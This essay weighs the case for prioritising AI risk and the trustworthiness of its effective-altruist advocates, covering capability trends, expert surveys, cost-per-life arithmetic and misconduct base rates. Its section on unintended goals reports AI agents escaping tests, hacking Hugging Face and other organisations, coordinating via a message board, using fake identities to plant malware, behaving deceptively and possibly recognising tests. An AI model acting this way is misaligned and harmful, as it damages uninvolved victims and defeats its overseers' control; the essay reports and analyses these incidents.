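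Conflict-of-interest rules go further by removing some of the temptation. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, is less strict and accepts money from large AI companies. As of March 2026, MIRI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on donations from employees of the leading companies. The Center for AI Safety's campaign against Anthropic suggests that it isn't afraid of offending those donors, but people wouldn't have to guess if it published a rule.

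Strict rules also have a drawback. An evaluator that refuses money from everyone who got rich from AI has to find it elsewhere, and Coefficient Giving already supplies a large share of the philanthropic funding for AI safety. The philosopher Leif Wenar, who put EA's philosophy "on trial" in a *Wired* essay, expects Anthropic's employees to mostly honour their pledges to donate, and he would be enthusiastic if they used the money to improve their own industry. But he still thinks the companies will find it hard to resist competitive pressure without industry-wide accountability.

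Wider recruitment would make everyone less dependent on one network's judgment. Coefficient Giving has asked other funders to enter the field and "correct our blind spots". *The MisAnthropic Statement* shows that people from well outside the usual circles will get involved, since its signatories include the environmentalist Bill McKibben, the economist Oliver Hart and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. But signing a statement is much easier than evaluating a model, and newcomers who learn the job entirely from existing experts may pick up their blind spots.

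## How much of the case depends on trusting its advocates

An auditor is useful only where outsiders can't look for themselves, and some parts of the priority case are much easier to look into than others. The case has five premises:

1. AI will soon match or exceed people at most tasks.
2. Such systems may pursue goals that nobody intended.
3. That could cause a catastrophe.
4. Effort now can make the catastrophe less likely.
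5. This effort is a better use of money and talent than the alternatives.

Researchers can measure how capable AI systems are and how they misbehave. Claims that this misbehaviour could end in catastrophe rest mostly on argument and expert opinion. Hardly anyone has evidence on how much safety work helps, and what people should give up to pay for it is partly a value judgment.

### AI will soon match or exceed people at most tasks

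The best-known measurement comes from METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR sets people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

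Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours will complete 80% of tasks that take a person just under 7 hours and 20% of tasks that take 108 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the best public models have a time horizon of roughly 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and they found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

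Anyone can check the trend rather than trust METR, because METR publishes its analysis code and raw data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR tested would make them 2.3 times too long or too short. Stronger people may also have attempted the harder tasks. That bias could change the doubling time too, and testing for it would take data that METR hasn't released.

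*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found another problem. A task that takes a person 30 minutes is barely harder for AI than one that takes 2 minutes, but difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

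A more serious doubt is that such tasks leave out work that models may do less well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that the recent speed-up in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can easily train models on such problems.

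*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best models of September 2026, one extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate is 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. Some requests in real work may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the internal figures. Even so, a gap that wide is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as "more than three days of an employee's work".

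An outsider can therefore confirm that AI is improving very fast at tasks with checkable answers. The claim that it will soon do most of what people do is a forecast, and some of the evidence for the boldest forecasts is secret. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They changed their minds largely because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Because the new forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate, the two are not independent evidence.

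### Such systems may pursue goals that nobody intended

Until recently, most of the support for this premise was theoretical. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company, Hugging Face. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, describes hundreds of AI agents coordinating through a message board and hacking the company to improve their results on a cybersecurity test.

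OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three more break-ins. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that none of the victims had noticed. The test was a game in which the model has to find secret information hidden on another network. The instructions said the network was a simulation with no internet access, but the models were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm running the test. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported deceptive and harmful behaviour by both companies' models in its own tests (Moon, *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, 2026). Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026) adds that one agent invented fake identities to plant malicious software.

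People disagree about what these incidents show. Anthropic said it had seen no model pursuing a goal of its own, because each was doing what the test asked and most wrongly believed that the targets were part of it. If so, the fault lay with whoever set up the test. But the older models carried on after finding evidence that they had reached the real internet, and only the newest one stopped. In the British test the model was supposed to have internet access, so a wrongly connected network can't explain what it did.

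Anthropic's account has changed. It wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later retreated from the letter, and its chief executive agreed that the company could have handled it better. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

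A model that breaks into a stranger's computers to win a game is pursuing its assigned goal by means that nobody wanted. The incidents are good evidence for that part of the premise. The usual argument for catastrophe also depends on a model forming lasting aims of its own and defending them against correction, and the incidents are weak evidence for that.

It is harder to check how often models misbehave. Mills' unnamed sources say that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Some come from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most have caused no known harm. Anthropic reports that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs, in tests where escaping was the only way to complete the task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records that found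 four serious break-ins. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of the records, and Anthropic's model Claude read them. Nobody outside the company can repeat the search, which relied on Claude to recognise misbehaviour by Claude.

OpenAI's decision to shelve a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, rests on equally private evidence. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had dropped the release because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Outsiders haven't seen the tests, but they know that OpenAI gave up a launch in a fierce commercial race, which it is very unlikely to have done over results it didn't believe.

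### That could cause a catastrophe

None of the break-ins came close to killing or disempowering much of humanity. METR's October review attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited capabilities, which will not stay limited if they keep doubling. METR also had little evidence to work with. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight". They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

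METR had much more access for its second review, in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

No experiment can show directly what a system far more capable than any existing one would do, but researchers can test parts of the argument. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Urbina and colleagues, who easily turned an AI system built to design medicines into one that proposed thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. That supports the claim that AI could give people access to lethal means they now lack. The claims that a misaligned system would use such means and that nobody could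 stop it rest on an argument that anyone can read and on the opinions of people who have thought about it.

The most official summary of those opinions is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries back it. Its second edition, published in February 2026, before the summer's break-ins, concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities they would need to escape human control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely such an escape was, so readers can't settle the matter by deferring to the report.

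Surveys show that researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, over half of the 1,580 researchers put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10% or more. In the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or at leading conferences, between 38% and 51% put it that high, depending on the wording of the question.

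The 2023 answers also show how rough these numbers are. Researchers asked about AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave a median answer of 5%. Others, asked about the same outcome arising specifically because people couldn't control AI, gave a median of 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the figures many respondents gave can't have been carefully worked out.

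Only about 15% of the researchers Grace's group contacted in 2023 replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to reply. But even if every researcher who didn't reply would have put the risk below 10%, between 6% and 8% of everyone contacted would still have put it at 10% or more. The survey therefore shows that more than a small sect takes the danger seriously. It can't establish whether the danger is real, because AI researchers are experts in building AI and have no special training in forecasting its effects on the world.

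### Effort now can make the catastrophe less likely

Safety work has had some small successes. Anthropic's first search missed a group of test runs, and staff found the company's fourth break-in because they were gathering records that METR had requested. The newest of Anthropic's models to reach the internet by mistake stopped when it detected that it was online, perhaps because the company had trained it better, though a single case can't establish that. OpenAI's tests led it to hold back a model it would otherwise have released.

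None of these successes shows how far anyone has reduced the chance of a catastrophe. Mills reports that security researchers think simple fixes would have prevented part of what made the Hugging Face incident look so dangerous. Others told her that attempts to restrain capable models often fail, because people have to anticipate every way around a barrier and the models find ways no one had thought of.

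Cotra (2026) argues more bluntly, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught their models to do well on those tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good behaviour under test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Ajeya Cotra is not an opponent of the field; she spent years at Open Philanthropy helping to decide which AI safety work to fund.

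If the critics are right that early EA money and talent sped up the race between AI companies, some safety work has also made catastrophe more likely. Outsiders must mostly rely on the people who would spend the next billion dollars to judge whether it would help.

### Evidence with no ties to effective altruism

To see how much of the case depends on EA and the rationalist community, one can set aside all work by people with close ties to either and look at what remains. This test is too strict, since it excludes even good data because of who collected them.

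METR's evidence would be the biggest loss if readers stopped trusting the advocates. Its evaluation work began inside the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that accepted $1.25 million from Bankman-Fried's foundation and said after FTX collapsed that it would return the money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people she was auditing would have to step aside. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but readers who can't see the redacted evidence still have to rely on its judgment.

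Several other sources are less separate than they look:

- *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls METR's chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, so on AI capabilities the chart and the report aren't two independent sources.
- Grace's surveys come from AI Impacts, a group that for years had its home at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The respondents are mostly outsiders, but the group wrote the questions, and wording matters a great deal here.
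- One of Swoboda's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Their paper examines three popular arguments against worrying about extinction.

Bengio came to the subject from outside EA, but LawZero, the non-profit he launched in 2025 to build safer AI, has taken money from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. He went public with his fears before the funding came, so it can't explain them, though it might make them harder to give up. Hinton is a clearer example of someone who reached the conclusion independently. Neither man has published a calculation behind his estimate of the danger, so anyone who relies on them is accepting the testimony of very well-qualified witnesses.

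Without the evidence from sources connected to the advocates, the first premise loses METR's chart, which is its best, but little else. OpenAI and Google publish figures on how their own staff use AI, and anyone can test a current model on a programming task. If Naam is right, those sources support a slower forecast than METR's chart does. The premise about unintended goals also holds up fairly well in its modest form. The British tests came from a government, and OpenAI had no wish to disclose that its models had hacked another company. A company may like to appear to own a powerful machine, but admitting to break-ins invites lawsuits and regulation.

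The premise about catastrophe would then rest on the published argument, on Hinton, and on whichever survey findings would hold if the question were worded differently. Informed sceptics such as Mitchell and LeCun would count for more against it. On that evidence, someone might reasonably put the probability of catastrophe at a few per cent instead of Hubinger's 10% or more, and would still accept the premise. The premise that effort helps would lose nearly all its support, because people with ties to EA or the AI companies have done so much of the work.

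### Priority for the sake of people alive today

Even a few per cent might be enough to justify unusual effort, and that doesn't take any concern for people who haven't been born yet. Suppose a government or a group of donors spends $10 billion on reducing the risk. About 8 billion people are alive, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill all of them. The expected number of lives saved is 8 billion multiplied by the chance of the catastrophe and by the share of that chance which the spending removes:

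| Chance of catastrophe | Share of it the spending removes | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 4 million | $2,500 |
| 1% | 1% | 800,000 | $12,500 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 400,000 | $25,000 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 80,000 | $125,000 |

GiveWell's figures, $1.4 billion for more than 340,000 lives, work out to about $4,100 per life. AI safety therefore saves lives more cheaply than malaria nets only in the most optimistic row. For a donor who can choose any cause, the case for prioritizing AI risk depends heavily on the numbers. At a 5% risk, the spending would have to remove about 0.6% of that risk to match malaria nets.

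Governments usually accept far higher costs. US transport officials will support a safety rule that costs up to roughly $13 million per life it is expected to save. If the US government paid the whole $10 billion, counted only its own 340 million people and used the most pessimistic row, it would save an expected 3,400 Americans at about $2.9 million each, well within that limit.

Someone can also reach the conclusion without adding up expected lives. Most people think a company shouldn't expose its neighbours to a serious danger without their consent, however large the benefits. The US nuclear regulator's safety goal is that accidents at a power station should add no more than about 1 in 2 million to a neighbour's annual risk of a quick death. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone within 20 years is about 1 in 2,000 a year, which is a thousand times higher. Anybody who thinks the nuclear standard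 is roughly right has a reason to demand much more proof of safety from AI companies, whatever they think about the far future.

#### Where the judgments come in

Both arguments depend on a probability that nobody has measured. If the AI risk over 20 years were one in a million instead of 1%, it would be a tenth of the nuclear limit. Even if the same $10 billion removed 1% of that risk, it would save only 80 lives in expectation.

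People who agree on the numbers can still reasonably disagree about long shots. In the most pessimistic row, there is a 99.999% chance that the money makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens, whereas malaria nets are almost certain to save somebody. A donor can prefer being sure of helping a few people to taking a tiny chance of saving everyone without making an arithmetic mistake.

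Delay is the most awkward drawback for people who care only about those now alive. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, putting it off by a year would mean around 6 million more deaths, which is more than the number of lives the spending saves in the most hopeful row. But delay might also reduce the risk much more than the spending does, which would reverse the result. A longtermist can treat a year's delay as trivial compared with the whole future, but someone who cares only about people now alive can't. Dropping longtermism therefore makes a long pause harder to justify, while leaving most other safety work as attractive as before.

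Other critics say that talk of extinction takes attention from harms that AI is already doing, such as misinformation and biased decisions. Swoboda and colleagues examine a version of this argument in which fear of extinction feeds hype and investment in AI. Investment in AI that generates text and images rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They also think the extra money could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. They answer the claim that the warnings caused the boom, but a regulator with 50 inspectors would still have to choose which harms to assign them to, since an inspector testing for takeover risk isn't checking a hiring program for bias.

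Outsiders have to trust advocates most on how much of the risk the spending would remove. They can take the chance of catastrophe from a survey, discount it heavily and still have a usable estimate. No survey or experiment shows what fraction of that risk the spending would remove, and the people asking for the money are also the ones best placed to estimate it.

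## Whether AI risk advocates misbehave more than comparable groups

Anyone who has to rely on the advocates' own accounts of what their work achieves has reason to ask whether they are less honest than other people. A list of scandals can't answer that, because any group of several thousand adults will include some who cheat, harass or assault people. Answering it requires comparing the group's rate of misconduct with the base rate, which is the rate in a comparable population.

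These cases differ so much that each kind needs its own comparison group. Bankman-Fried is best compared with rich donors and founders of fast-growing companies, since most people never have the chance to misuse $8 billion of other people's money. The men accused of harassment are better compared with academics and with people in other communities where members work, live and date in the same circle. The man charged with attacking Altman's house is best compared with people on the fringes of other protest movements.

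### Donors and founders

In *Rates of criminality amongst Giving Pledge signatories*, two effective altruists investigated signatories of the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away most of their money. They searched for each name with words such as "lawsuit" and "crime", but stopped after 115 of the 232 signatories because the work took too long. About 25% had been accused of financial misconduct, and the researchers counted 10% as convicted of it. Altogether, 41% had faced at least one allegation of substantial misconduct of any kind.

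Readers found a lot wrong with those figures. The researchers had counted civil judgments as convictions, although a civil case requires less proof than a criminal one. A lawyer pointed out that 4% of the signatories had spent a day in prison, compared with about 5% of Americans over a lifetime, and that 8% of American adults have a felony conviction. By that standard, the billionaires are not unusual. They compare much worse with companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, since only 1–2% of its most valuable companies had faced serious allegations of fraud. But billionaires are usually older than those companies' founders and have had more time to get sued.

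Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2026) made a much more careful count in *Venture Fraud*. They searched court records, regulators' announcements and news reports, and found 614 American start-ups founded since 2000 that had taken venture capital and faced allegations of fraud. Among start-ups that had raised at least $10 million, 1.85% had faced such allegations. The count includes many dismissed lawsuits, because courts often dismiss cases on procedural grounds, but excludes bribery, insider trading and personal misconduct. The rate is for companies and could differ for individual founders.

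Crypto founders would be an even closer comparison for Bankman-Fried. The industry's crime rate may be high, since the former heads of Celsius, Terraform Labs and Binance have all pleaded guilty, but nobody can calculate it from three notorious cases without knowing how many people have run large crypto companies. Critics who list the scandals around AI safety similarly fail to account for how many people work in the field.

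### One fraudster among ten donors

Suppose AI safety has had ten major donors and one was a fraudster. The observed fraud rate would be 10%, more than five times the rate for start-ups, but ten people are far too few to establish a rate.

The exact 95% interval for one case in ten runs from about 0.25% to 44.5%. If the true rate were 0.25%, a group of ten donors would include any fraudsters only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 44.5%, the group would include fewer than two only 2.5% of the time. One case in ten is reasonably compatible with any rate in between, so donors to AI safety could be much more or much less honest than start-up founders.

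One fraudster among ten donors isn't very surprising, either. If each donor had a 1.85% chance of being one, the chance of at least one would be 17%. At the 10% rate the researchers reported for Giving Pledge signatories, it would be 65%.

The definition of misconduct matters a lot here, because a second case would make a big difference. A commenter on the Giving Pledge figures pointed out that Ben Delo, another large EA donor from the crypto industry, also had a felony conviction. He had pleaded guilty to failing to run proper checks against money laundering at the exchange he co-founded, and President Trump later pardoned him. Delo's offence wasn't fraud, so a total that includes him shouldn't be compared with the start-up rate, which covers only fraud. If he were counted anyway, there would be two offenders among the ten, and the chance of finding two or more at that rate is only 1.4%.

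The same commenter suggested counting scandals per year that each donor has been wealthy, since those who have been rich for longer have had more time to cause one. If 10% of a charity's donors cause a scandal over an average of 20 years, the rate is 0.5% a year. If the ten AI safety donors had each been rich for five years, their two scandals in 50 donor-years would be a rate of 4% a year, eight times as high, with a 95% interval from just under 0.5% to about 14%. So even this calculation, which favours the critics, doesn't quite rule out the ordinary rate of 0.5%. The commenter suspected that young donors and crypto money explained the difference, but thought the sample was too small to be sure.

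All of these calculations also make the critics' case look stronger than it is because of how the group was chosen. People started asking about the honesty of AI safety donors because one of them had turned out to be a fraudster, and a group chosen for containing an offender will always have at least one.

### Harassment within effective altruism

Sexual harassment is common enough that data on a few thousand people could yield a meaningful rate. The best public record of complaints is Wise (2022), *Our team's work on interpersonal harm in the community*. It describes all 19 cases of harm between people that the Centre for Effective Altruism's complaints team, which included Julia Wise, handled in about a year. They ranged from a past sexual assault to someone who seemed to be exaggerating their accomplishments. Wise thought EA was "not that different" from other communities, given that thousands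 of people were involved.

Young (2026), in *EA sexual harassment*, tried to quantify that impression. He judged that three to six of the 19 cases clearly involved sexual misconduct and put the community's size at 4,700 to 10,000 members, which gives an annual rate of 0.03% to 0.13%. At Harvard, Stanford and MIT, the annual rate is 0.6% to 2% for reports of sexual misconduct to the responsible office and 0.09% to 0.17% for formal investigations. Young concluded that he had seen no good evidence that EA was unusually bad.

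His readers objected that he was comparing different things. Universities have long-established offices for these complaints, and each university defines and records misconduct in its own way. One woman wrote that men had made unwelcome advances to her at more than half of the ten or so EA conferences she had attended, and at none of about 20 other professional conferences. She had reported none of it, partly because EA mixes work and social life so thoroughly that she wasn't sure what the rules were. If people told the Centre about only one incident in ten, the true rate would be 0.3% to 1.3%. Nobody knows what share of incidents is actually reported, in EA or at the universities.

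Surveys avoid this problem by asking people directly, and they usually produce much higher figures. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard professor Katie Hinde links harassment to academia's "leaky pipeline"* (2014) describes an online survey of more than 650 scientists who do fieldwork, half of them anthropologists, in which 64% reported gender-based harassment in the field, a category that included remarks about sex or physical appearance. People with a bad experience may have been more likely to respond. Comparing that 64% with Young's 0.13% also can't show that anthropology is worse than EA, because the first figure covers everything respondents remembered and the second covers a year's complaints to one office.

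It is fairer to ask both groups the same questions, as Scott Alexander did in a 2018 survey of his blog's readers. Young quotes a comment that summarises the results. Among women who identified as effective altruists, 18% said they had experienced sexual harassment at work, compared with 20% of other women. But only 99 of the women were effective altruists and 270 were not, so the true rate among effective altruists could plausibly be anywhere from 11 percentage points below that of other women to 7 points above it. In California, where much of the AI safety community lives, women who were effective altruists reported more harassment than other women, though they were also younger and the samples were even smaller. The questions covered respondents' whole lives, so much of the harassment may have had nothing to do with EA.

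Larger efforts have followed. *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women* describes a project that staff at the Centre began in December 2022. In *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment*, Moss (2023) invited effective altruists to answer a separate questionnaire on harassment. Young says that the Centre's project included about 40 interviews, but he couldn't find any published output from it. The results of the questionnaire don't seem to be public either. Publishing these results could settle much of this argument.

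### What the public gets to see

Suppose two groups each have 10,000 members, ten of whom are offenders. Reporters watch one group closely and have an 80% chance of exposing each of its offenders. They find the other group boring and have an 8% chance of exposing each of its offenders. On average, the public will hear of eight offenders in the first group and about one in the second, although the two groups have the same rate of misconduct. There is a 43% chance that the public will hear of no offenders in the second group and conclude that it has none.

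Dividing the number of known cases by the chance of exposure would correct the error, since 8 divided by 0.8 is 10, and so is 0.8 divided by 0.08. But nobody knows the chance of exposure for AI risk advocates, and several factors raise or lower it.

Fame and wealth probably increase the amount of misconduct that becomes known. Reporters will cover misconduct by a billionaire who gave money to prevent the end of the world, but local papers may not cover a dentist who defrauds his partners. Readers of the Giving Pledge study disagreed about whether rich people also attract more prosecutions. Some thought the authorities target people with money, but others replied that the rich can afford better lawyers and that tax audits of high earners have fallen sharply.

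EA's habit of public self-criticism also raises the number of reported cases of misconduct. Few communities publish a year's worth of complaints about their own members. Durham University's figures for reported sexual assault rose because it had begun to address the problem by making assaults easier to report. Young, who studied there, recalls that it then ranked at or near the top of British universities for reported assaults for several years.

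Loyalty, fear and legal settlements can keep misconduct hidden. In one case Wise describes, a member of a local group reported unwanted touching by another member but didn't want that person to know. When the group's organiser asked Wise for advice, she could suggest little. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, posted in February 2026, a former employee of the Centre writes that senior staff did nothing for nine months about a document that an outside investigator later judged to be sexual harassment. The colleague who had told her about it was afraid of getting into trouble. The former employee's settlement with the Centre left her free to speak, which surprised her lawyer because such agreements usually require silence.

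It isn't clear whether AI risk advocates misbehave more or less than comparable groups. The most famous donors probably face more scrutiny than almost anyone, so there are unlikely to be many billionaires in AI safety whose fraud remains hidden. But private abuse by a grantmaker or senior researcher is much easier to hide, especially if the victims need the abuser's approval to keep working.

Dyck and colleagues dealt with uneven exposure by comparing companies that had recently listed on the stock market, all of which come under intense scrutiny. Venture-backed companies were 4.4 percentage points more likely than similar companies without venture capital to face a class-action lawsuit within two years of listing, a gap equal to 54% of the average rate. Researchers studying AI safety could similarly compare people whom reporters and regulators watch equally closely, such as chief executives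 of large technology companies who have warned about extinction and those who haven't.

### Who counts as a member

A misconduct rate also depends on who counts as a member of the group. TIME noted in its 2023 investigation that anybody can call themselves an effective altruist, and Young's estimate of the community's size spans a factor of two.

The worst errors come from using one definition of the group to count offenders and another to count members. Suppose a movement has 1,000 professionals and 9,000 people who read the blogs and post in the chat groups, and one professional and four of the others commit serious crimes. The rate is 0.1% for professionals and 0.05% for the whole movement. A critic who counts all five criminals but divides by the 1,000 professionals will get 0.5%, which is five times too high for the professionals and ten times too high for the whole movement. The alleged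 perpetrator of the attack on Altman's house had posted in a public chat forum, so anyone who counts the attack against AI safety researchers is making this mistake.

Defenders are tempted to undercount misconduct by deciding after each scandal that the offender never belonged to the movement. A movement that always does this will have a misconduct rate of zero. The Giving Pledge took Bankman-Fried off its list after his arrest, so he was missing from the count of misconduct among its signatories. Rationalists have a better reason to exclude LaSota, because they had broken with her before the killings. But effective altruists were still celebrating Bankman-Fried a month before FTX collapsed, so any honest count of their donors has to include him.

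To avoid both errors, a researcher would decide who counts as a member of the group before looking at who misbehaved. The group might be everyone who attended a major EA conference in 2021, or everyone who received an AI safety grant that year, and these people would still count as members whatever they did later.

Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who attended her first EA conference in 2017, complains in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that the public judges the movement by "its loudest minority", the people who put the chance of extinction above 50%. Most of the people she knows in AI safety work on narrower problems such as computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls, and many of them would rather not be called "AI safety". She also says AI safety is becoming a separate movement, as newcomers join through its own courses without any interest in EA.

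She is right that a few conspicuous people shape the reputation of a much larger group. But the minority she describes is loud about its beliefs, and most of the people who committed the worst offences were not the ones making the loudest predictions. Bankman-Fried, for example, was best known for crypto. A quiet majority may not be well behaved either, since people can get away with more when nobody notices them.

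Olvera mentions in passing that, after many conversations, she suspects more of the loud minority privately see a smaller chance of extinction and "convey certainty to spur action". If so, they are misleading people about AI itself, which is a better reason to doubt their warnings than anything that happened at FTX. But this is only her impression, and campaigners against other dangers may well exaggerate just as much.

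The split between the two movements also limits what the harassment figures can show about AI risk advocates. Suppose that 1,000 of EA's 10,000 members work on AI in the San Francisco Bay Area and that 5% of them experience harassment each year, compared with 0.5% of members elsewhere. The overall rate would be just under 1%. EA's average could therefore be low even if harassment were a serious problem among the people who produce most of the arguments about AI.

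### Three reasons the rate might be higher

Even if someone proved that AI risk advocates misbehave more than their peers, the beliefs might not be to blame. A high rate could have at least three causes:

- **The beliefs cause misconduct.** People who think the world is at stake may find it easier to excuse a lie, or to overlook a colleague's abuse.
- **The movement attracts risky people.** Some may have been reckless, unstable or predatory before they ever heard of AI risk.
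- **Group living and weak oversight cause it.** Members share houses, employers and funders, and nobody outside the circle checks what they do.

Only the first would count against the outlook itself, which Torres and Tan criticize when they blame an ideology. The others would be reasons to vet donors or hire an independent complaints officer.

#### Whether moral views change conduct

The idea that beliefs cause misconduct assumes that people's moral theories affect their behavior. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this on professors of ethics, who think about right and wrong for a living. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), they suggested that moral reflection might make people better, do nothing, or lead people to moral truths that they then ignore. It might also be what they called toxic, giving clever people excuses for what they already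 wanted to do. This last possibility is close to what critics suspect about Bankman-Fried.

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, pooled 17 measures comparing ethicists with other philosophers. They checked whether professors voted, paid conference fees, answered emails that seemed to come from students, and left rubbish in meeting rooms. They also asked about giving blood, donating to charity and phoning their mothers. Ethicists broke the relevant norm in 20.8% of 8,477 observations, and other philosophers did so in 21.1% of 9,568. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 points against them.

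Ethicists clearly did worse on only one measure, the return of library books. Of the ethics books that were off the shelf, 8.5% were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books. With 17 measures, one bad result is likely to occur by chance, though defenders of toxic reflection could cite this one as evidence.

The ethicists did have stricter opinions. In the survey, 60% said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, slightly more than the 33% of other philosophers. Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us* (2019) describes a repeat of the survey with 417 German-speaking professors, which again found that ethicists behaved no better on most questions, though this time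 they reported eating less meat.

These studies give reason to doubt that holding a moral theory changes conduct much, for better or worse, but they don't show that effective altruism has no harmful effect. Ethics professors may teach a theory without living by it, whereas effective altruists join a movement in order to act on their conclusions. Many of them give away a tenth of their income, and if their beliefs can lead them to do that, the same beliefs could also lead them to do harm. The studies also measured everyday lapses, not serious crimes. If an outlook caused three extra serious crimes for every 10,000 people who held it, the increase would be 0.03 percentage points, far too small for Schwitzgebel and Rust's interval to rule out.

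Beliefs might also make misconduct more common by changing how bystanders react. Huet's reporting for Bloomberg suggested that fear of an AI catastrophe made some people more willing to excuse abuse. If that attitude is common, offenders will go unpunished and may offend again, even if fear of AI never made anyone an abuser.

#### Whether the problem is the people or the oversight

A movement that asks people to take strange ideas seriously and act on them will attract some people who are unusually willing to break rules, as Brennan suspected of the rationalists. It may also attract young men who are comfortable with risk, and young men commit more crime than other people almost everywhere. Both effects could raise the movement's rate of misconduct even if beliefs about AI changed no one's behavior.

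The best evidence on oversight comes from outside AI safety. Dyck and colleagues found that start-ups whose founders controlled the board were 88% more likely to commit fraud than those where investors controlled it or shared control. The pattern held even within the same company as control of its board changed. A company's governance predicted fraud 5.6 times as well as its founders' characteristics, and the founders' age, sex and education made no difference once governance was taken into account. That fits FTX, which had no serious board. But the researchers did not measure founders' beliefs about ethics or the future, so they couldn't compare the influence of beliefs with that of boards.

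They also found that start-ups that first raised money in a boom committed more fraud later, probably because eager investors asked fewer questions. Investors have been very eager to fund AI, so more fraud among AI founders is to be expected in the next few years, whether or not those founders worry about extinction.

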